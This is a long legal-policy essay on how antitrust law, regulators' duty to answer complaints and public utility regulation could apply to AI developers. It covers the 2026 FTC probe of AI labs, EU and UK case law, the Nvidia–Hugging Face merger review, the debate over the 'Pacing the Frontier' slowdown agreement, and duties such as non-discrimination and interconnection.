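In 2026 the FTC did act against AI developers. On 30 September it confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into possible risks to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it also covers METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On 29 September, technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord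 at the White House. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, describes the investigation as the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI agents going rogue.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). In the latest reported step, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

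Section 5 did not oblige the FTC to open its investigation, and no complainant could have forced it to. That freedom let the agency move within months, while the organisations that petitioned the EPA waited ten years. But the FTC could also narrow or end the investigation without justifying the decision to a court. Its priorities may follow the president's, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny.

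The investigation does little to help Developer A's rival. It concerns harm to consumers, and a company can have excellent safeguards and still refuse to deal with a competitor. The investigation would even make an abdication claim harder, because the FTC could cite it as proof that the agency had not given up on supervising the industry.

### The European Commission has to answer

If Developer A and its rival did business in the European Union, the rival could complain to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities. The Commission is nearly as free as the FTC to choose which companies to pursue, but it must give complainants a proper answer.

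The leading case, *Automec II* (1992), began when BMW's Italian subsidiary decided not to renew a car dealer's contract. The dealer, Automec, asked the Commission to make BMW supply it again. The Commission declined to pursue the complaint, partly because Italian courts were already dealing with the dispute. The court now called the General Court upheld that decision. It held that the Commission need not investigate every complaint or decide whether an infringement has taken place. The Commission may set priorities by weighing how much the alleged infringement matters to the European market, its own chances of proving the case and how much work this would take. But it must carefully consider the facts and legal arguments in a complaint and give reasons for rejecting it.

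The rival would file a formal complaint and show a legitimate interest, which a competitor claiming harm can normally do. If the Commission intends to reject the complaint, it must give the rival its reasons in writing and at least four weeks to respond. If the Commission still wants to reject the complaint after that, it must issue a formal decision, which the rival can challenge in the General Court. An American complainant to the FTC has no comparable right.

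Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union would let the rival sue the Commission for failing to respond to its complaint. The rival would first have to call on the Commission to act. If the Commission did not state its position within two months, the rival would have two more months to sue. The court could declare the failure unlawful, and the Commission would then have to take a position. A reasoned rejection would be enough, so the rival could use Article 265 to get an answer to its complaint but not to force an investigation of Developer A, let alone access to its model.

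The rival's challenge to a rejection would usually fail if the Commission had addressed the rival's main arguments and explained, for example, that a national court was better placed to resolve the dispute. The General Court checks whether the Commission got the facts and law right and whether it made an obvious error of assessment, but does not set the Commission's priorities.

Complainants sometimes win in court. In 2004 a federation of independent watch repairers complained that Swiss watchmakers were refusing to supply them with spare parts. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2008, but the General Court annulled the rejection in 2010 because the Commission had not properly justified its view of the market or its conclusion that the case mattered too little to pursue. The Commission then opened an investigation and rejected the complaint again in 2014 with fuller reasons, and the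 General Court upheld that decision in 2017. Thirteen years after complaining, the repairers had obtained an investigation but no order to supply the parts. The rival also wants a larger company to supply something that company would rather keep to itself, so it should expect a similar risk.

### British courts ask what the power was for

*Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968) shows that even a power granted without the word "shall" can carry some obligation. Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the national Milk Marketing Board paid them too little compared with farmers elsewhere. The other regions could outvote them on the board. Under the statute, a committee would investigate such complaints if the minister told it to. He refused, partly because he might face pressure to act on the committee's findings.

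The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the farmers by four votes to one. Parliament had given the minister discretion so that he would promote the statute's policy, so he could not use it to defeat that policy. Fear of political embarrassment was not a lawful reason for refusing. The court ordered him to reconsider the complaint according to law.

A British judge can examine the reasons for a refusal without first finding guidelines in the statute, whereas an American judge following *Heckler* presumes that a refusal to enforce is beyond review. If Britain's competition authority rejected the rival's complaint because a minister wanted to protect Developer A from embarrassment, *Padfield* would give the rival a strong case.

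The difference shrinks when an agency has a respectable reason for not acting. The Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating arms sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi threats to end cooperation against terrorism, and in 2008 the House of Lords upheld that decision. A competition authority that gave priority to clearer or more harmful violations would have an even stronger legal position. The dairy farmers' right to lawful consideration also did not get them the result they wanted. After the ruling, the minister sent their complaint to the committee, which found in their favour, but he declined to follow its recommendation.

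## Using antitrust law and knowing where it stops

An agency that takes up the rival company's complaint, or the rival itself if it sues, still has to prove that Developer A broke the law. A large market share is not illegal in itself, and American antitrust law allows a company to become a monopoly by making a better product. European law is stricter with dominant companies, but it too requires some form of abuse. The complaint about the in-house model also concerns a refusal to deal, and courts are especially reluctant to intervene in such cases.

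### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing between competitors, and section 2 bans monopolisation. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. If an AI developer grew without buying competitors or making deals with them, only section 2 could apply to its growth. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a company violates section 2 if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained that power, rather than growing through a better product, business skill or historic accident.

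The government's search case against Google shows what antitrust law allows and what it prohibits. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google was free to build the best search engine, but it broke the law through contracts that paid Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, which kept competitors from reaching the users they needed to improve. In September 2025, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for the Gemini AI app. A similar case against Developer A would need similar evidence, such as contracts that forbid cloud providers from working with other developers.

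The rival would also struggle to prove monopoly power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Developer A has 45% of all paid access to models. Even in the narrow market for the strongest models, its share of 64.3% would barely exceed the 64% that Hand considered doubtful. A claim of attempted monopolisation can succeed with a smaller share, but the rival would have to prove exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

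### From ski tickets to telephone networks

An American company, even a monopolist, may generally choose whom it deals with. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four. Then the larger company demanded that Highlands accept a much smaller share of the revenue, and ended the ticket when Highlands refused. It also refused to sell Highlands lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict in its favour, because the jury could conclude that the larger company had given up sales and goodwill in order to weaken a competitor.

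The Court narrowed that exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The 1996 telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local network with competitors, and Verizon was filling their orders badly. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of those competitors sued under section 2 and lost. Justice Scalia placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and pointed to two differences. Verizon had never dealt with its competitors voluntarily, so its conduct did not show that it was sacrificing profit to hurt them. It also did not sell the disputed services to the public, whereas the defendant in *Aspen* sold lift tickets to the public.

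Both differences weaken the rival's case, because Developer A has never sold the use of its in-house model to anyone. Scalia's general reasons for caution also apply. He thought forced sharing makes companies less willing to invest and that courts are badly placed to set the terms. A judge who ordered access to the model would have to decide what each query should cost, how much computing capacity Developer A must set aside, and which safety checks the rival must pass.

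The rival would have a better case if Developer A had sold it access to every previous model for three years, then cut it off on the day the rival launched a competing product, while still selling to everyone else. Those facts would resemble *Aspen*, although the rival would still have to prove monopoly power. As things stand, section 2 is a poor way to get the outside access that Cotra wants for in-house models, which would almost certainly require a new statute.

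### Europe's special responsibility

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50% and have found it at shares between 40 and 45%, so Developer A might qualify. Under the courts' rulings, a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. It can break the law by doing things a smaller firm may freely do, such as offering customers a discount for buying only from it.

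Even so, European law protects a company's decision not to share its assets. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the home-delivery network of a much larger competitor. The European Court of Justice said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that was indispensable. To meet the last condition, the publisher had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as its competitor, not just for one with its own small circulation.

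The Court limited that test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused to make Android Auto work with the energy company Enel X's app for finding and booking electric car charging points, and Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court held that indispensability does not matter when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies to use as well as itself. Refusing access can be an abuse if the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers, even if the app can stay on the market without it. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must do the necessary work within a reasonable time, and may charge a fair price for it.

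If Developer A built its in-house model only for its own use, *Bronner* applies and the rival will probably lose, because four other companies sell access to models and the rival may be able to build or buy a substitute. The newer case becomes relevant if Developer A opens the model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with its most capable model in April 2026. The rival could then argue that Developer A runs a platform for others and is excluding a competitor from it. Developer A would reply that it chose partners who could handle a dangerous system safely, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

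Under these rules, in both the US and Europe, a developer has the strongest legal protection against being forced to share a model if it never lets outsiders use it, which is also when outsiders know least about what the model can do.

European authorities have been more active where an AI service needs access to an established platform. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to bar competing AI chatbots from WhatsApp's business tools, and Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in the meantime. WhatsApp had been open to those chatbots before, so the complaint is much closer to Enel X's than to the rival's.

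### The Digital Markets Act and AI

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring the European Commission to prove an abuse first. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it meets a test of financial size and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. They must, for example, let other companies' products work with their operating systems on the same terms as their own products.

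The Act applies only to ten listed types of service. AI models are not on the list, so as of late 2026 the Act covers AI mostly through other services. A chatbot could count as a virtual assistant if it can use other services on a person's behalf, or as a search engine if it searches the web. The Act also affects AI products that a gatekeeper connects to a service the Act already requires it to open up. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot providers may receive the search data that Google must share with other search engines. Cloud computing is on the list, and in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Act.

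This could help the rival put its own assistant on people's phones. It would not give the rival the in-house model, even if Developer A became a gatekeeper, because the duties concern services that customers already use.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Merger law lets an authority act before a company has abused its power. The largest current test in AI is Nvidia's plan, announced on 3 September 2026, to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download open models. According to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, a report from Taiwan, shareholders would receive $11.9 billion and up to $1 billion would go towards keeping employees. The platform hosts more than 3 million models, and over 18 million developers use it.

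The HHI is little help here, because Hugging Face does not sell chips and buying it would not change Nvidia's share of the chip market. But Nvidia could use the platform to protect its position in chips, for example by making models there run well only on its own processors or by making models designed for other chips harder to find. An authority would ask whether Nvidia could do this and whether it would profit from it. The danger is limited because developers can download open models and host them elsewhere, but most people look for models where everyone else publishes them.

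The US Department of Justice has been asking whether Nvidia's deal to acquire Hugging Face would give it control of a key distribution point for AI. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which draws on Reuters, gives the fullest account of the questions. Officials have also looked at Nvidia's earlier purchases of the software companies SchedMD and Run:ai, and at an agreement to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and recruit its engineers. They want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. That practice could violate antitrust law whether or not the merger goes ahead.

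By 29 October the department had not issued a second request, the formal demand for documents that extends a merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and promises to keep the platform open to other chip and cloud companies. Such promises can matter in court. When the department tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, Time Warner's television networks offered distributors arbitration over prices and no blackouts for seven years, and the government lost in 2018 and again on appeal. Nvidia's pledge would deserve similar weight only if other companies could enforce it.

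The European Commission may not be able to review the deal. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, explains that the Commission can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million a year. Nvidia is paying roughly 86 times that amount, so the price reflects an importance that turnover does not measure. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. They fear that open models would free Europe from dependence on a few model developers but make it more dependent on Nvidia's chips.

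A dispute over the much smaller Run:ai deal may settle how far the Commission's power to review mergers extends. Nvidia was buying Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software makes AI chips work more efficiently, and the deal also fell below the EU thresholds. Italian law lets the national authority call in some mergers that are too small for normal review, and Italy used that power to refer the deal to the Commission. The Commission approved it without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review it, and the EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

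If Nvidia loses, a country with a similar power could refer the Hugging Face deal too. If Nvidia wins, that route may close, but others would remain. Germany and Austria can review some mergers based on their price, provided the target does enough business there, and can then ask the Commission to take over. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that authorities may examine a completed purchase as a possible abuse of dominance if no merger review took place, though undoing a merger after two companies have combined their staff and software is much harder than stopping it.

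### The agreement to "pace the frontier"

Competition authorities usually worry that AI companies will exclude one another, but in 2026 several companies created the opposite problem by proposing to cooperate. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the signatories' dilemma that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

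On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan in which Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever other companies did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly supported the plan the same day.

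Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer says private agreements between profit-making companies are the wrong way to control AI.

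The plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement exists. A company may follow a competitor's example, and praising a competitor's essay commits it to nothing. Amodei's statement that coordination would need government support suggests that the companies had not yet agreed to coordinate. The plaintiffs can answer that competitors sometimes form an illegal agreement by accepting a public invitation to act together. They can also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the companies need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work". They must then show that the agreement harmed them, which will be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models, as several did that autumn.

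### Why a genuine pause looks like a cartel

A firmer agreement would carry much greater legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn others "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are among those condemned per se, and a pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and selling products. Felstead compares several designs for a pause, drawing on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

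| Design | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Its own contract with an auditor requires it, sometimes because another company's model failed | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | It has promised its competitors | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Statute | The law requires it | Largely absent |

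Companies will agree to pause AI development only if they can verify that others have stopped and punish anyone who cheats. These features make a pause look illegal, because a price-fixing cartel also needs them to keep its members from secretly undercutting one another. A cartel enriches its members at the expense of customers, while a sincere pause protects people who may never have bought anything from the companies. But a pause could do both, since developers that slow down together also spend less on research and can keep selling their existing models for longer.

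Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because the dangers of AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

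### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year.

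On 15 September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has criticised large technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

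Critics of the industry reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown that froze every company's position would benefit the leader.

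Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and the most common answer was that companies need guidance from the agencies but no exemption. One respondent recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that shut out competitors. The Department of Justice can already tell companies whether it would challenge a specific plan, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. This guidance gives limited protection because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

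Much useful cooperation carries less risk than a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the forms it can take. If a developer tells its competitors how to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, all of them can offer a safer product and still compete on price and quality. If they also exchange release dates, that information would help them avoid competing. An antitrust exemption could cover sharing the safety method and exclude sharing release dates.

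It is less clear whether competition itself makes AI safer. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports one official view that it does. That view has some merit, because customers can leave a careless developer only if they have an alternative, and several independent developers are less likely to share the same flaw. But customers cannot punish a company for risks they cannot see or that fall on strangers. Competition is therefore more likely to make chatbots reliable than to prevent a catastrophe in a laboratory.

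Legislation would avoid most of the conflict. If a statute required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, and elected officials would have chosen the level. American law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for such a statute, even if it would hurt their competitors. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Ferguson's objection would still apply to the details, because a rule that only the richest companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition as effectively as a private agreement.

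### Should antitrust pursue power itself?

The dispute over the exemption is partly about what antitrust is for. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly asked whether conduct harms consumers through higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. Robert Bork made the best-known case for this approach in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Supporters value the approach because it lets judges test claims against evidence and lets companies know in advance what the law forbids. They also fear that officials with a broader mandate would punish companies for political reasons. One of the Chamber's respondents warned that if safety can justify harm to competition, agencies will soon weigh whatever other social goals are in fashion.

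The older tradition treats private power as a danger in its own right. Senator John Sherman compared monopolists to kings when he argued for his antitrust bill in 1890, and in *Brown Shoe* (1962) the Supreme Court recognised that Congress had wanted to protect small businesses even if that meant somewhat higher prices. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* applies this tradition to AI. He argues that dominant firms can shape policy in their own favour and block regulation that the public wants, and that a country that depends on one chip manufacturer could lose its supply to a war or a storm. A court that considers only harm to consumers could miss these dangers, especially while companies are still cutting prices to win customers.

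Sitaraman is right that these harms are real, but that doesn't mean antitrust judges should deal with them. A judge can estimate whether an exclusive contract raised prices, but would find it much harder to determine how large a developer must be before its lobbying threatens democracy. Splitting the developer in two might also just create two companies that lobby for the same interests. The consumer approach is also broader than its critics sometimes suggest, since a merger that made models less safe or slowed their improvement would harm consumers even if access were free.

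Congress could make market concentration itself grounds for legal action. In 1972 Senator Philip Hart proposed a law that would have presumed monopoly power wherever four or fewer companies made at least half of an industry's sales. The four largest firms in Developer A's market have 95%, so the presumption would apply. The bill would have let a company defend itself by showing that a break-up would destroy substantial efficiencies. Developer A might well succeed with that defense if splitting its research teams and computing power would make its models worse. Congress never passed the bill, which is one reason American law still requires a bad act as well as a powerful company.

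### Capability that grows inside one company

If Developer A uses its in-house model to speed up its own research, it gains power without buying a competitor, signing an exclusive contract or refusing to sell something it used to sell. American law treats this as growth through a better product, however large the lead becomes. European law would let the Commission act if Developer A then abused a dominant position, but not merely because it had become dominant. The discoveries in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI made with unreleased models also involved no sale, merger or exclusion. An antitrust agency can demand documents about a suspected violation, but it has no general duty to find out what an AI model can do.

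Antitrust is also slow. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 because the judge required proof that Meta still had a monopoly and found that TikTok and YouTube had become serious competitors. That requirement is a sensible safeguard against breaking up a company that the market has already weakened, but such a slow process is no help if a lead in AI could become decisive within months, as Cotra fears.

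Antitrust law would help the other two complainants even less than the rival. The benefits claimant suffered an unfair decision, and even a perfectly competitive market in AI models would not entitle her to reasons or a hearing. The newspaper was dropped as a customer, which is usually lawful. It might have a case if Developer A had joined with other suppliers to exclude it, or if Developer A ran a competing news service and had enough market power to damage competition by cutting it off. If Developer A simply disliked the newspaper's articles, the newspaper would probably have no antitrust claim.

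## Deciding whether to regulate AI as a public utility

Antitrust enforcers usually have to prove that a company did something wrong. Public utility regulation instead imposes continuing duties on a whole type of business, whether or not anyone in it has misbehaved. A legislature that took this approach could require Developer A to readmit the newspaper without showing that the company had monopolised anything.

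### What makes a business a utility

Electricity and water are the familiar examples, but American law has treated a much wider range of businesses this way. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, mentions railways, banks, telephone networks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers had no checklist and looked for a family resemblance to businesses they already regulated. Sitaraman finds three common features:

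- Customers use the business mainly as an input to other activities, as a farmer uses a railway to reach a market.
- It usually sells a service rather than a good. Customers cannot trade the service among themselves, which gives the provider power over them.
- Competition works poorly. One or a few firms may be able to serve everyone most efficiently, the service may become more valuable as more people use it (a network effect), or customers may find it costly to switch.

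OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water, but a company can charge for a service by usage without accepting a utility's duties.

### How well each layer fits

Chips are an essential input, and very few firms can make the best ones. But chips are goods, so a cloud company that buys processors can stockpile or resell them. An American commission would also have little control over the most concentrated stages of production, which are in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Utility rules make the most sense here as a temporary response to scarcity. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers and manufacturers could be required to serve customers equally until supply improves.

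Cloud computing fits the public utility model best, and the difficulty of switching providers is a stronger reason than market share. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, competition authorities in the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom have found restrictions on moving data, closed connections and incompatible technical standards that make switching expensive. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gives Amazon 29% of revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, which together contribute 1,410 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration. If no other provider has more than 5%, the total cannot exceed 1,600, which is below the US merger guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

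Models are harder to classify. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates that Anthropic receives 40% of business spending on access to models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Those shares give an HHI of more than 2,800, far above the figure for cloud computing. The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. They also show that customers can move quickly, because OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 and electricity companies don't lose customers at that rate.

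Ramzanali and Rajan reply that frequent changes of leader may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader can exploit its customers for a few months, and that a short lead in a fast-moving field can become permanent. This is a good answer for a start-up that will fail if its competitors get a better model first, but a weaker one for the newspaper, which could probably wait a few months or use a slightly worse model.

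Some scholars, including Narechania, think that AI models have features of a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Suppose that training a competitive model costs $2 billion a year, and answering all of a country's queries costs $10 billion, however many firms share the work. One developer could serve the country for $12 billion, while five would spend $20 billion. The cheapest arrangement may not be the best one, because part of the extra $8 billion would fund separate research teams that may find different ways to improve the models, whereas much of the extra spending on competing railways would go to duplicate track.

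AI applications are a poor fit for public utility regulation. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes a thriving market for them, and many are final products rather than inputs to something else. An assistant built into nearly every phone might be an exception.

The case for utility regulation is therefore strongest for cloud computing. But if Developer A rents its computing from someone else, a law on cloud services would protect it as a customer rather than restrain it, so the three complainants would need rules for models.

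### The tools and their AI versions

A duty to serve would require Developer A to supply anyone who pays and follows reasonable rules, much as English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers since at least the fourteenth century. Developer A could still refuse a customer who used the model for fraud, but a regulator could check whether that was the real reason. Utilities often also need permission to stop a service, as American railways did from 1920 if they wanted to abandon a line. A similar rule would help the benefits agency if Developer A tried to suddenly withdraw the model the agency relied on.

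**Non-discrimination.** In 1887 Congress banned railways from giving some shippers unfair advantages over others. Ramzanali and Rajan would stop model providers from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in access, speed, price or quality. Providers could still offer different tiers of service at different prices, and refuse customers for reasons such as crime or security. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) would also ban providers from using their customers' data to build copycat products.

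Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose AI coding assistant ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In spring 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. After reports of a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson cited the need to prioritize lasting partnerships, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf. The OpenAI deal never closed, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf's users can now choose from more than 20 models, including Claude.

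Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have prevented the cut-off. It might have, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main competitor was not in the same position as other customers. The newspaper has a simpler case, because writing critical articles does not make it a different kind of customer. If a legislature passed such a rule, the newspaper would have a more direct remedy than any other branch of law gives it.

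**Price rules.** Railways and telephone companies had to publish their prices and charge everyone accordingly. For electricity, state commissions usually go further and set prices so that the company can collect a certain total each year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose Developer A has invested $20 billion, spends $6 billion a year on operations and is allowed to earn a 10% return. If its assets last 40 years, like a power station, depreciation is $0.5 billion and customers pay $8.5 billion in the first year. If its chips and models are obsolete after four years, depreciation is $5 billion and customers pay $13 billion. The regulator would have to guess how soon each model will become outdated, and a wrong guess would affect customers' bills more than a dispute about the rate of return. The formula also rewards a company for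 investing more than it needs, since its profit is a percentage of its capital.

Price regulation does not guarantee low bills. Flood (2026) reports in *Governing the Grid* that US utilities requested a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025. Commissions don't grant every request, and some increases cover real costs, but households still face historically high bills. For AI models, published prices look more useful than regulated ones, because they would expose favouritism and leave competition to keep prices down.

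**Interconnection.** Telephone companies had to connect their networks to one another and later to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that a business could move an application from one developer's model to another's with little rewriting. If the newspaper really needs a year to switch, a common API would shorten that time, and nobody would have to investigate Developer A's motives. They also discuss federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while keeping their data to themselves. That would spread the benefits of data more widely, but any flaw in the shared model would affect every company that relied on it.

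**Structural separation.** The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own cargo. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider separating cloud computing from models and applications, but would leave chips and cloud together for now because integrating them might be beneficial. They think such a ban is easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment, since a regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* would require dominant technology companies to sell their cloud businesses.

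High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* argues that separation would not solve any problems. One practical difficulty is that a regulator would have to decide where the basic service ends. Cloud customers often want a database along with the computers it runs on, for example, and the regulator would have to say whether the provider may sell both. The conflict of interest is easier to see in tools built on AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in May 2026 that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, would probably buy the coding tool Cursor and gain a reason to favour its own model there. SpaceX now owns the tool, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (DevOps.com, December 2026). Separation would not protect the newspaper, though, since a company that sells only models can still act against a customer it dislikes.

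**Entry licensing.** Airlines and nuclear power stations need licences for safety reasons. Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gives two more reasons for limiting entry. Railways once wasted fortunes on competing lines that then went bankrupt, and newcomers who serve only urban customers, who are cheap to serve, can take away the revenue that pays for expensive rural service. The safety reason applies best to AI. A regulator could license certain models only after tests, or require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. If the law required a licence to use a model and not just to sell it, licensing could directly cover Developer A's in-house model.

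Governments run libraries and postal services alongside private booksellers and couriers. These public options give people an alternative and put pressure on private prices. Narechania and Sitaraman favour a publicly run cloud computing service for AI. They warn that the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers computing power, could end up buying that power from the same few companies that dominate cloud computing.

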